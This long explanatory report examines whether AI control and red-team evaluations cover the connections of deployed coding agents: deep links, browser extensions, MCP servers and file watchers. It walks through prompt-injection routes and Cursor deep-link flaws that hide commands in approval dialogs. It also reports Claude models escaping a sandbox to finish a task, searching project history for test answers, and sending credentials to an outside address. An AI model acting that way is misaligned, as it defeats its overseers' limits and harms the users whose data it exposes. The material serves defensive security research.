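# Do AI control evaluations cover the ways into deployed AI agents?

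## Agents, their connections and the tests they undergo

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or filling in web forms. A chatbot only returns text, while an agent can edit files on a laptop or send a message from its user's account. Two of the best-known agents for programmers, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, appeared in early 2025. Both can run on the programmer's own machine, where the programmer's files and passwords are stored.

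Developers and outside researchers often test agents on a copy of a project, in a container with few outside connections. The product that a customer installs has many more. It may open when someone clicks a link, work inside a browser already logged in to a dozen sites, and take data from programs that other companies run. Whether a good test result holds for the product depends on which of these connections the testers included.

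### One request through a coding agent

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, provides tools and controls which actions run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also uses "harness" for the layer that provides tools and manages the model's input. The model can act on the computer only through the harness, which treats some of the model's text output as requests for action.

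Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one such request through OpenAI's harness. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to its readers. The harness places this request at the end of the model's input, after general instructions from OpenAI, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox, standing instructions gathered from several sources, and the name of the current folder. The sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach.

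The model outputs a proposed action, in this case a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation, including the README, back to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool request, which may take hundreds of rounds.

The model receives the user's request and the README's contents in one sequence, so a sentence in the file that reads like an order can change what the model proposes next. In a prompt injection, someone deliberately places instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent acts for someone other than its user. Codex labels each item with a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The label influences the model but doesn't guarantee that the model will weigh the item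 accordingly.

Bolin's example passes quickly over authorisation, the step between the proposal and the action in which the harness decides whether the proposed action may run. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 coding harnesses, describes the same loop but treats authorisation as a separate step. Claude Code's history shows how much this step can vary. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the product at first asked the user before every file change, command and network connection, and users approved roughly 93% of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which commands run largely without asking the user, which cut the requests by 84%. It later added "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides in the user's place. The classifier misses about 17% of the actions in which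 the agent oversteps its task. In recent versions, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

Zhu and colleagues measured how the authorisation step affects the success rate of attacks. They ran the same acting model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses on two coding tasks with attacks planted in the surrounding material. The attack success rate was 29.2% when a second model reviewed each request for permission and 95.6% when the harness approved everything automatically.

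An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of checks for an attack's effects, that succeed in a test. The two ways of counting can give very different results. Zhu and colleagues count effects, and one of their tasks has five checks, including whether the agent deleted recovery snapshots and whether it uploaded a secret token. A rate of 20% on that task could mean that one run in five produced all five effects and the rest produced none, or that every run produced one. A rate that counts attempts is also hard to interpret, because attackers can try again. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a rate of roughly 0.1% against Claude Opus 4.7 for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to earlier failures.

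### Links, browsers, tool servers and watched files

An integration point is a place where a deployed agent connects to other software. An input channel is a route by which text, settings or commands reach the agent or its harness. Four kinds of integration point recur in current products.

The first is the link, which can open an application and pass it data. For example, clicking an email address on a web page opens a mail program because that program has registered the prefix `mailto:`, known as a URL scheme, with the operating system. Claude Code registers `claude-cli://`. An engineer who gets an alert can click a link in the team's troubleshooting guide, and Claude Code opens in the right project with a question about the failure already typed in. According to Anthropic, nothing reaches the model until the engineer presses Enter.

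Browser extensions let an agent use a browser. A programmer who has just built a sign-up form can ask Claude Code to test it, and the agent opens a tab, fills in the fields and reads any errors. The agent also shares the browser's login state, as Anthropic explains, so it can access the programmer's Gmail too, subject to the permissions set for each site.

An MCP server is a program that provides tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. For example, a server might give an agent access to the user's calendar. When the user asks the agent to find a free afternoon next week, the agent reads the calendar entries, some of which are invitations written by other people.

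Last, a file watcher acts automatically when a file appears or changes. Many software projects keep settings in a small file called `.env`. A programmer can have Claude Code watch that file and run a command to reload the settings after each change. Anthropic notes that the command runs no matter what wrote to the file. Kiro's *Hooks*, which documents a similar feature in Amazon's coding tool, gives the example of a style checker that runs whenever the agent saves or edits a file of TypeScript code. A Kiro hook can insert a prompt into the agent's conversation instead of running a command.

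One integration point can open several input channels. For example, an MCP server supplies descriptions of its tools, which the harness may load before any work begins, and results each time the agent calls a tool. Someone who controls only the data, such as the sender of a calendar invitation, can put text in the results but not in the descriptions.

Channels also differ in whether they end at the model or in the harness. The text of an invitation ends up in the model's input, and the model may or may not act on it. A changed `.env` file can set off a command in the harness without the model making any decision. A test of how well a model resists prompt injection measures only the first case. Harnesses usually guard against the second with a trust prompt, a dialog asking the user whether to trust a folder, tool or action. This works only if nothing in the folder takes effect before the user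 answers. After outside researchers reported cases in which something did, Anthropic began advising developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections like requests from the open internet.

People can start Claude Code from a terminal, a desktop application, an editor, a website, a Slack conversation or an automated build system. Anthropic says the underlying loop is identical in all of them. Testing Claude Code from the terminal therefore covers the loop that Slack users get, but not the route by which a Slack message reaches it.

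### Who plays the adversary

A red-team evaluation is a test in which people or programs play the attacker to find out how a system fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, and adds that in AI this often means searching for inputs that cause undesirable behaviour. The attacker is usually an outsider. In a typical test of a coding agent, the attacker controls a document, a tool description or a web page, and tries to make the agent act against its user.

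A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model itself worked against them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares AI control with ordinary computer security, since both try to keep a system useful while an adversary looks for flaws in it. CSET notes that in AI control, however, the immediate source of the threat is the agent. The assumption that the model works against its safeguards need not be true of any present model, because the evaluation is meant to find out what would happen if training had failed in a way that nobody noticed.

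Integration points matter in both red teaming and control evaluations, but for different reasons. A red team treats each connection as a way into the agent. For example, somebody may have written instructions for the agent on any page that the browser extension can open. In a control evaluation, the same extension matters mainly because it lets the agent reach every account that the user is logged in to. Safeguards that held for an agent with a command line and a copied project have not yet been tested on an agent with access to somebody's email.

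Neither result can substitute for the other, because a model that ignores every planted instruction might still do something on its own that its user never wanted, and a model with no bad intentions may be easy for a stranger to mislead. Both kinds of test can also miss the same gap. The sandbox that Bolin describes applies only to the command tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. If either kind of test ran with the command tool alone, it tested a sandbox that does not cover the other tools.

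### Three risks and three things to defend

Anthropic sorts the security risks of its agents by where the harm begins:

- **User misuse.** A user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Running a destructive command without understanding it counts, and so does asking the agent to get round an annoying check.
- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox in order to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.
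- **External attackers.** Someone attacks through tools, files or the network. This covers prompt injection as well as conventional attacks on the software that runs the agent.

Control evaluations address the second risk. Red-team evaluations mostly address the third, with some attention to the first.

Anthropic applies its defences to three components: the environment, the model and external content. Defences in the environment, where the agent runs, set hard limits. If a password never enters the sandbox, for example, nobody can steal it from there, whatever goes wrong. Defences on the model, such as training, instructions and classifiers, make bad actions less likely without ruling them out. External content is everything that reaches the agent from sources the developer does not control, such as web pages and the output of MCP servers. Anthropic warns that auditing a connector does not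 mean auditing the data it delivers. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still deliver a poisoned README.

The listed risks can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to run. It resembled routine setup work, but one step told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the instructions but an innocent user submitted them, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the transfer.

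A limit in the environment can protect against all three risks at once, and evidence that it works in one kind of evaluation may apply to another. Evidence about the model's judgement depends much more on how the text reached the model. A model that almost never follows a single injected instruction in a benchmark can comply nearly every time when the instruction comes from its own user.

### Which channels were present?

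A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable under stated conditions. For an agent, those conditions have to include its connections. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, notes that because developers now deploy models with tools, memory and external interfaces, evaluation outcomes may depend substantially on how testers configured the system. It recommends that evaluators document the system version, the environment and the assumptions that connect observed behaviour to risk.

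A test gives direct evidence about the input channels that are present in both the test and the deployed product. A safety claim about the product's other channels needs a further argument, which the test does not supply. A good argument might be that the product ships with the channel switched off, or that some limit in the environment holds however the input arrives.

$D$ differs from one customer to the next, since a user who installs a browser extension and two MCP servers has a different product from one who installs none. A channel can also be present in a test without carrying any attack. Zhu and colleagues gave the agent a user's instruction in each of their 2,500 trials but never made that instruction hostile, because they wanted to keep the legitimate task fixed. This choice is reasonable and openly stated, but it means that their attack success rates provide no evidence about the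 route used in the February exercise. A reader who wants to apply a published result to a product therefore has to find out which channels the testers connected and which of those an adversary was allowed to use.

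## What published test environments include

Most published tests of agents follow the same pattern. The testers start a container, an isolated software environment that can be created from a saved image and discarded afterwards. Inside it, they give the agent a fixed task and a fixed list of tools, and plant hostile material where the agent is likely to look. When the agent stops, a checker determines what it did.

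### How testers build a trial

In a task called Job Scheduler Backoff, from the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the user asks for code that retries failed jobs after a delay, along with some maintenance and release work. The request is honest, but the maintenance and release documents that the agent consults present several harmful actions as required steps. The agent can skip those steps and still finish everything the user asked for.

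Each trial starts in a fresh container with a fixed version of the harness and its own copy of the task files, and can last up to eight hours. Fourteen checks then run outside the agent's environment, nine on the requested work and five on the harm. The checks are ordinary programs that inspect files, database entries and records of what outside services received. Zhu and colleagues don't rely on the agent's own account, because an agent can refuse in words and call the forbidden tool anyway. They run each combination of task, harness and security setting ten times, since the same model may act differently from one run to the next.

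The tool list and the planted material determine which channels are present and which are hostile. The checker tests only for effects the designers anticipated, so an agent that did other damage would pass.

According to *Introducing ControlArena*, an announcement from the UK's AI Security Institute, public environments for control evaluations look similar, with a simulated setting that supplies a codebase, tools, legitimate main tasks, harmful side tasks and scoring.

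### Six attack surfaces, eleven evaluations

Zhu and colleagues use "attack surface" for any resource, interface or stored state that an adversary can manipulate to change what the agent decides or what the harness runs. They distinguish six, according to what the adversary controls. They also list eleven evaluations of coding agents, their own among them, and mark which surfaces each one covers. Adding up their entries gives these counts:

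| Attack surface | What the adversary controls | Evaluations covering it (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent instructions and skills | Standing instruction files, and packages of instructions for particular jobs | 7 |
| Repository and workflow artifacts | Code comments, documentation, configuration files, issue reports | 5 |
| Tool interfaces | Tool descriptions and the responses that tools return | 3 |
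| External services and execution dependencies | Web services, downloaded packages and scripts | 2 |
| Knowledge and memory | Records that the agent relies on | 1 |
| Direct user input | The user's own request | 1 |

Seven of the eleven evaluations cover a single surface. Without Zhu and colleagues' own benchmark, only two evaluations would cover tool interfaces and none would cover knowledge and memory.

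An evaluation that covers a surface may still test little of it. Zhu and colleagues test knowledge and memory with one task out of 23, in which the agent queries a database that contains false case records. Because every trial starts in a fresh container, the task can't test whether something an agent stored in one session misleads it in a later one. Four tasks test tool interfaces, two by planting text in what the tools return and two by planting it in the tools' descriptions.

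The six surfaces do not include link handlers, browser extensions or file watchers. Some of the material that arrives through them would still fit one of the six, because Zhu and colleagues sort attacks by what the adversary controls, regardless of route. A web page that an extension reads could count as an external service, and a watched file as part of the repository. A prompt that a link fills in is closest to direct user input, although a stranger may have written it. But the integration points themselves have no category. No entry in the list records a test of the code that interprets a link, of an extension's access to logged-in accounts, or of the rule that runs a command when a file changes.

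Suppose a tester plants a sentence on a web page and the agent downloads the page with a shell command. The result is evidence about how the model treats that sentence, but not about what the agent could do after reading it in a browser where the user is logged in to a bank.

Two of Zhu and colleagues' tasks resemble a file watcher in one respect, because installing a package or running a validation tool triggers a data transfer that the model did not choose. The agent still has to issue the installation or validation command, whereas a file watcher can act when the agent has done nothing.

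The choice of harnesses narrows the coverage further. Zhu and colleagues ran six harnesses that they class as open source and left out all 13 closed-source products in their sample, including Cursor and Kiro. They explain that closed-source products are harder to test reproducibly and that automated runs may not match how a person works in a graphical editor. The benchmark therefore did not cover Kiro's hooks, which can act when someone saves a file.

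### Gaps in the wider literature

The eleven evaluations all concern coding agents. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a broader sample of 50 papers, of which 45 deal directly with agent security and 5 with older techniques that could apply to agents, such as software signing. It sorts the papers by trust boundary, an interface where assumptions about integrity, confidentiality or authorisation may fail.

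Seventeen of the 50 papers examine the boundary between outside content and the agent. Eight examine the boundary between the agent and its tools, and four examine the boundary between a protocol such as MCP and the tools behind it. Only three examine how an organisation and the people operating its agents depend on each other, and two examine registries and the supply chain. Both supply-chain papers are from the older engineering work, so Chen and colleagues place none of their 45 agent papers at the boundary where MCP servers and plugins arrive from public registries.

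They also count papers by stage in the life of a product:

- operations: 20
- testing: 19
- execution: 19
- design: 16
- deployment: 7
- implementation: 5
- input: 3
- memory: 3

These figures add up to 92, so many papers must count more than once, and most of the 20 papers under operations discuss the subject only briefly. The low figure for deployment matters most for installed products, because deployment covers default permissions, staged releases and the rules for admitting third-party tools, which determine many of the connections a customer's agent will have. The three papers under "input" are harder to interpret because input is not one of the six stages the review defines.

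Chen and colleagues then compared ten benchmarks with eight measures of how well an agent platform is run. None of the ten appears in Zhu and colleagues' list, so the two reviews describe separate sets of tests. Six of the eight measures had no coverage in any benchmark:

- how often tools exceed the scope they declare
- how long recovery takes after a compromise
- whether actions and memory entries carry a verifiable source
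- whether a changed plan needs fresh authorisation
- how complete the audit records are
- how quickly revoking a permission contains the damage

The benchmarks partly covered the other two measures. One included attacks on memory but did not measure whether they persisted across sessions. Three benchmarks reported how much useful work an agent completed with defences switched on.

The reviewers chose the eight measures themselves, and most of the benchmarks aimed only to measure how often attacks succeed. The zeros are therefore a poor guide to the benchmarks' quality, though they do show which claims the benchmarks cannot support. Some of the gaps would be difficult to close at present. Nobody can measure how often tools exceed their declared scope until tools declare a scope in a standard form, and a test that lasts one session cannot detect an effect that appears in the next.

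A larger survey of 274 papers, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), found a similar concentration. It concluded that researchers test user queries and tool responses heavily but largely neglect messages between agents and the output an agent produces when it reviews its own work. The finding on user queries seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues, whose list has only one evaluation for direct user input. The difference probably comes from the samples, since the survey covers agents of every kind. There is much less evidence on how coding agents respond to hostile prompts than the survey's finding suggests.

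### The environments closest to products

The most elaborate of these environments is DTap, introduced in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It has more than 50 simulated services and systems, including counterparts of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 domains such as finance, travel and coding. Where a service has an official MCP server, DTap's replica has the same tool names, descriptions, inputs and return formats. Otherwise, DTap copies a widely used community version.

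The attacks can enter through text that an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a product review, or through tool descriptions, skills and the user's prompt. DTap's benchmark has 1,998 tasks in which a third party attacks an honest user's agent and 1,878 in which the user is the attacker. The second group covers the direct user input that Zhu and colleagues left out. As in their benchmark, a program checks the final state, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through.

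DTap also has a simulated browser, which the agent operates through 27 tools in seven groups. Five groups handle navigation, page content, clicks and typing, tabs, and the mouse pointer. The other two handle saved passwords and payment cards, which the agent can fill into forms. Passwords, cards and browsing history last throughout a task and disappear before the next one. The browser opens a replica shop with about 90,000 products, so a tester can plant instructions in a product review and see what an agent with a stored credit card does.

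DTap's simulated browser comes close to an agent working in a user's browser, but it differs from an installed browser extension. The agent reaches the browser only through MCP tools, so the test doesn't cover an extension's own permissions or its connection to the harness. DTap's browser also comes with a single shop, while a real user's browser may be logged in to many unrelated accounts.

The other environments vary in how much they reproduce. The coding environment provides a single tool, which runs shell commands. On the simulated Macs, the attacker can plant scheduled jobs and start-up files, which run without the agent's involvement. The operating system triggers these, whereas a file watcher is a trigger in the harness.

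DTap's results suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the channel it uses. Attacks through skills and tool descriptions consistently succeeded more often than attacks through the surrounding environment. When the attacker was a third party, the attack success rate against Claude Code, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 4.5% in the browser domain and 56.0% in the coding domain. The tasks and attacks also differ between domains, so the gap does not measure the effect of the browser alone. Still, a developer who tested this agent only in the browser domain would not see how much more often attacks succeeded in the coding domain.

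The absolute rates also need careful interpretation. Chen, Liu and colleagues developed the attacks against a different agent, built with OpenAI's software and GPT-5.1. They kept the attacks that worked on it and ran them unchanged against the other agents. This makes the comparison between agents fairer, but it does not show how well an attacker would do after adapting the attacks to each one.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that cross from the web to the user's own computer. It covers computer-use agents, which operate a desktop and a browser much as a person does. The test environment connects a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system to replicas of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. An agent might read a hostile comment among installation advice on the forum and then act on that comment in the virtual machine. A program can check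 whether the agent deleted or leaked a file there. The attacker can add text only where an ordinary visitor could.

Liao and colleagues built their own environment partly because they saw two problems with OS-Harm, an earlier benchmark that also covers attacks across the web and the desktop. OS-Harm's virtual machine has unrestricted access to live websites, so a test attack might harm somebody outside the test. OS-Harm also uses a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the planted instructions might manipulate the judge as well as the agent.

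The first criticism, about testing on live websites, concerns the safety of the experiment, and live websites are closer to what a deployed agent encounters. The second, about using a model as judge, affects the results. Liao and colleagues use programs to check whether attacks succeed, but they use a model to judge how often agents attempt the harmful task. Their highest attempt rate, 92.5%, is therefore open to a similar doubt.

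In many of Liao and colleagues' runs, the agent starts on the page that contains the attack. They introduced this shortcut because GPT-4o often failed to find the page, and a run in which the agent never encounters the attack doesn't test whether it can resist it. They also ran tests from the beginning of the task, where agents had to find the page themselves. In these tests, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 50% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, so the high rates do not depend on the shortcut.

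RedTeamCUA still covers only a few routes. Each site has one place for planted text, and no attack begins in a desktop application, such as in a document already on the user's disk. Liao and colleagues note both limits. Chen, Liu and colleagues add that RedTeamCUA and similar projects have few environments and narrow domains. That description is fair when comparing RedTeamCUA's three websites with more than 50 simulated services.

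### Why designers simulate

One reason to simulate an environment is to keep it the same between runs, since a live website can change. Zhu and colleagues compare the same harness with a security setting on and off, which makes sense only if everything else stays the same. DTap's environments can return to any saved state, and Liao and colleagues restore their virtual machine from snapshots.

Simulation also keeps a test from doing real harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out that tool calls to a real MCP server act on live systems, and some of the effects are irreversible. In a replica, the tester can undo the damage if an agent sends money to an attacker or deletes a company's files.

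The third reason is cost, although the savings come mainly after the environment is built. Testers can run many containers at once without much computing power, but building DTap took 17 specialists 20 months and about 16,000 hours, plus about $120,000 in fees for using AI models. Running the agents can be expensive too. Because of the price of the leading models, Liao and colleagues limited agents to ten steps in the runs that began at the attack.

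Instruction files and repositories dominate the list of eleven evaluations, probably in part because they are easy to set up. A tester can copy a folder into a container in seconds, but testing a browser extension requires a browser, accounts, working copies of the sites behind those accounts, and a checker for each kind of harm. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that containers, automated runs and simulated services do not fully reproduce real deployments.

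When each team builds its own environment, the results are also hard to compare. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on the layer where an agent's decisions become actions on a computer. It found that researchers had proposed many sandboxes and permission systems but had almost never compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. A developer choosing between them has to rely mostly on each team's own tests.

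Researchers can test the product itself. Rashidi describes the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, which had a coding agent category that targeted Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor. Contestants had to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page, a repository or a media file, while the agent was doing a common coding job. The rules excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode, as well as prompts that made the model misbehave without crossing a security boundary. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products, although several of the attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendors already knew about.

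The contest targeted the products themselves, so it covered routes that a container test may omit. But its results cannot be used to calculate an attack success rate, because contestants choose their own attacks and may prepare for months, and nobody records the approaches they tried and abandoned beforehand.

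## Links that open and instruct an agent

Container tests usually leave out links that open an agent, because a link like Claude Code's `claude-cli://` does nothing until somebody installs an application that opens it. The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Between August 2025 and July 2026, researchers repeatedly found problems with its links for installing MCP servers.

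### How a click reaches the application

Proofpoint's *CursorJack*, which reports the security company's tests as of 19 January 2026, explains that Cursor registers the `cursor://` URL scheme with the operating system during installation. From then on, clicking any link with that prefix launches Cursor and passes it the full link, including whatever text the link's creator put after the prefix.

People can easily mistake such a link for an ordinary one. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) gives the example of an `msteams://` link that looks like a normal meeting invitation but opens the Teams application at a place the sender chooses.

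A Cursor link for installing an MCP server contains a name for the server and the settings needed to start it, which often include a command. When the user clicks the link, the browser asks whether to open Cursor. Cursor then shows a dialog with the server's name and settings, and warns that the server will run commands with the user's privileges. If the user clicks "Install", Cursor saves the settings and runs the command. Cursor runs the command again each time Cursor starts.

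The model is not involved in this, and the user may not have started a conversation with the agent. Training a model to ignore planted instructions therefore does not protect this route. Anyone who can get a link in front of a developer, by email, in chat or on a web page, can reach the dialog, which is the last safeguard before the command runs.

### Four reports about one dialog

| Date | Problem | Cursor versions | Severity (out of 10) | Cursor's response |
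|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | The dialog left out part of the command | Before 1.3 | 5.3 or 9.6 | Fixed in 1.3 |
| 4 November 2025 | A link could avoid the standard warning | Before 2.0 | 8.8 | Fixed |
| 19 January 2026 (tests) | Good and bad links produced the same warning | Not stated | None given | Closed the report as out of scope |
| 15 July 2026 | The end of a long command could be out of view | Seen in 3.4.20 and 3.9.8 | None given | Closed two reports as duplicates |

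The first two have numbers in the CVE system, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54133* (2025), which reproduces the official record, Cursor's dialog showed which program a command would run but not the command's arguments, which specify what the program should do. The attack took two clicks, one on the link and one in the dialog. Cursor fixed this weakness in version 1.3.

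The record includes a severity score of 5.3 (medium) from GitHub, which published the original advisory, and one of 9.6 (critical) from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). They used different versions of the scoring system, but agreed that the attack was simple, worked over the internet and needed some action by the victim. However, GitHub assumed a small loss of confidentiality and no other direct harm, while NVD assumed serious harm of every kind. NVD's view is easier to defend, since the attacker could run any command that the user could.

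The written description also gives the affected versions as "1.17 through 1.2", an impossible range. NVD's data starts the range at 1.1.7, so the description is probably missing a dot.

The November weakness, described in GCVE's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025), let a specially written link avoid Cursor's standard warning and hide the command. The user still had to accept the server. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025), the security company Cyata found that the dialog could appear to be installing Playwright, a well-known browser automation tool. Cursor patched the flaw within two days of its discovery. The official description lists versions up to 1.7.28 as affected, but the accompanying data lists all versions before 2.0.

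GitHub scored this weakness 8.8, although the outcome was much the same as in August. The user accepted a misleading dialog, and the attacker's command ran. The rise from 5.3 to 8.8 is therefore poor evidence that the second weakness was much worse.

Proofpoint's tests in January found that the dialog displayed the command but gave the same warning whether the link came from Cursor's own directory or from an attacker. A link could use any server name, and Cursor did not check that the link came from the company it named. An attack required one click on the link and one approval, and Proofpoint saw no way for an attacker to bypass both in the default configuration. Cursor closed the report as out of scope under its policy.

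Proofpoint also warned that a very long command might not fit in the preview. Adversa AI's *The Cursor deeplink vulnerability*, published on 15 July 2026, demonstrated this. The dialog displayed the arguments in a single-line box, so a user could see a harmless beginning but not the rest. In one of the attack's two versions, the link also looked like a request to review a colleague's code. Both versions took one click and one confirmation.

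According to Adversa AI, Cursor's reviewers identified the single-line box as the cause and said they had a report of it from 27 April. Eleven weeks later, the weakness was still present in 3.9.8, the newest version on the day Adversa AI published. Adversa AI sells security services for AI agents, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent, but its proposed fix, showing the whole command, is modest.

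The 2025 fix had added the missing arguments to the dialog, and the 2026 weakness let an attacker hide them again. Cursor kept repairing the display, but a stranger's link could still propose a command, and users still had to catch a malicious one by reading the dialog. Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told SiliconANGLE that in such products "the installation flow becomes a security boundary."

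Some defences rely less on the reader. Proofpoint recommends verified publishers and signed servers, as in an app store, and tighter limits on what an installed server can do. Adversa AI advises companies to allow only servers on an approved list, which would block an unknown server even if an employee clicked "Install".

### How much an approval protects

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that a person reading a dialog is a weak safeguard. But the figure does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a careful user would also approve most requests if most were harmless. It also covers actions an agent proposed while working, not prompts to install a server from a link.

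Anthropic's other observations are more direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The problem appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had changed how they supervised it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

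*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents, so this doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to solve the problem. The answers are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers.

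Approval prompts are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of them in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear. Even a short command can be hard to judge if it runs a script whose contents the user never sees.

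In three of the four reports, Cursor's dialog could mislead users even if fatigue did not stop them from reading it. In the record of the August 2025 weakness, for example, a user examines the dialog, clicks through and runs arguments that the dialog did not show. More careful reading would have helped most in Proofpoint's tests, where the command was visible.

Reducing the number of prompts, as Anthropic did with its sandbox, may leave people with more attention for the rest, but it cannot correct an inaccurate dialog. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval policies under an assumed model of fatigue and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter. A request to install a program from a stranger's link surely matters.

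The evidence partly supports the objection that these attacks need a click and an approval, and that a developer who would give both could also fall for an ordinary phishing page. Adversa AI concedes that links only modestly increase an attacker's chances. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of either numbered Cursor weakness when it assessed them in 2025, according to GCVE.

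The reply's assessment of the odds is reasonable for any one link, but an attacker can send the same link to thousands of developers and needs only one to accept. A developer's computer often holds passwords for a company's source code and live systems. Approval also offers little protection if the user has not seen what they are approving.

### Similar weaknesses in other agents

The reply also wrongly assumes that the attacker always needs an approval. Claude Code's links are designed to fill in a prompt and wait for the user to press Enter, but the security company Aikido lists a weakness in versions up to 2.1.117 that took effect before the user did so. While starting up, Claude Code could mistake part of the prefilled text for settings, and those settings could include commands to run when the session began. The text could therefore affect the harness before the user sent it to the model.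 Adversa AI describes the result as silent code execution. Anthropic fixed the weakness in version 2.1.118. Aikido lists it as "pre-CVE", meaning that Aikido found it before it was publicly disclosed or had a published CVE record.

An official record does exist for a weakness in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant whose Mac application registers `openclaw://`. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26320* (2026), a link could give the agent a message after the user confirmed it in a dialog. The dialog showed only the first 240 characters, but the agent received the full message when the user clicked "Run". The severity score is 7.1 (high). The weakness affected versions 2026.2.6 to 2026.2.13, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.14 in February 2026, while the Mac application was still in beta.

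The dialogs in OpenClaw and Cursor had nearly the same fault, but Cursor's link started a program directly, while OpenClaw's link sent a message to the model. What happened next in OpenClaw depended partly on which tools the user had allowed. A model's resistance to hostile instructions might therefore stop some attacks on OpenClaw, though the message would appear to have the user's approval.

Another official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-35020*, also involves Claude Code's link launcher, but it describes an attacker who can already change a setting on the user's computer, so a link from a stranger would not be enough. The security company Intruder notes that the record is tagged "disputed".

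Adversa AI also surveyed the links that other products accept. It says most mainstream coding agents have a link that can lead to installing or running something, but its table has a clear "yes" for only four of eleven entries: Cursor, Warp, VS Code and Windsurf. A link to OpenAI's Codex only fills in a prompt, and several open-source agents register no URL scheme at all. The products differ enough that testing one product's links would reveal little about another's.

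### No link handler in the benchmarks

Two searches of research preprints found no agent security benchmark that includes a link handler. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the model that reviews permission requests receives them through a software bridge, so its decisions would not change if the dialog on a person's screen cut off the end of a command.

The closest published test examines desktop applications in general. In *Buzz to Boom*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 589 applications built with Electron, a framework that Slack and VS Code also use. These applications divide their work between processes, only some of which can run commands on the computer. The researchers looked for ways that outside data, such as the text of a link, could pass between processes until it reached one that could run commands. They used fuzzing, which means running software on many generated inputs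 to see what goes wrong, and tested each process separately before checking the whole route.

They found 23 previously unknown weaknesses, 22 of which let an attacker run commands. Developers had fixed 11 by publication. Testing each process separately found 17 more weaknesses than testing the whole application at once.

This method could suit errors like the one in Claude Code, where software misinterpreted the contents of a link. It is less suited to Cursor's dialog, because clicking "Install" ran the command in the link, as designed. To catch the fault in the dialog, a tester would have to compare the command that ran with the part of it shown on screen.

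## Browser extensions and built-in browsers

An agent that works in a browser shares it with other software, such as ad blockers, password managers and shopping tools. This software can change the pages that a person sees, and the agent reads the same pages. What else the software can affect depends on how the vendor connected the agent to the browser.

### Three arrangements

Some agents are themselves browser extensions, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome. *Open Sesame*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that Claude in Chrome has been downloaded more than seven million times and that OpenAI released an extension for Codex in May 2026.

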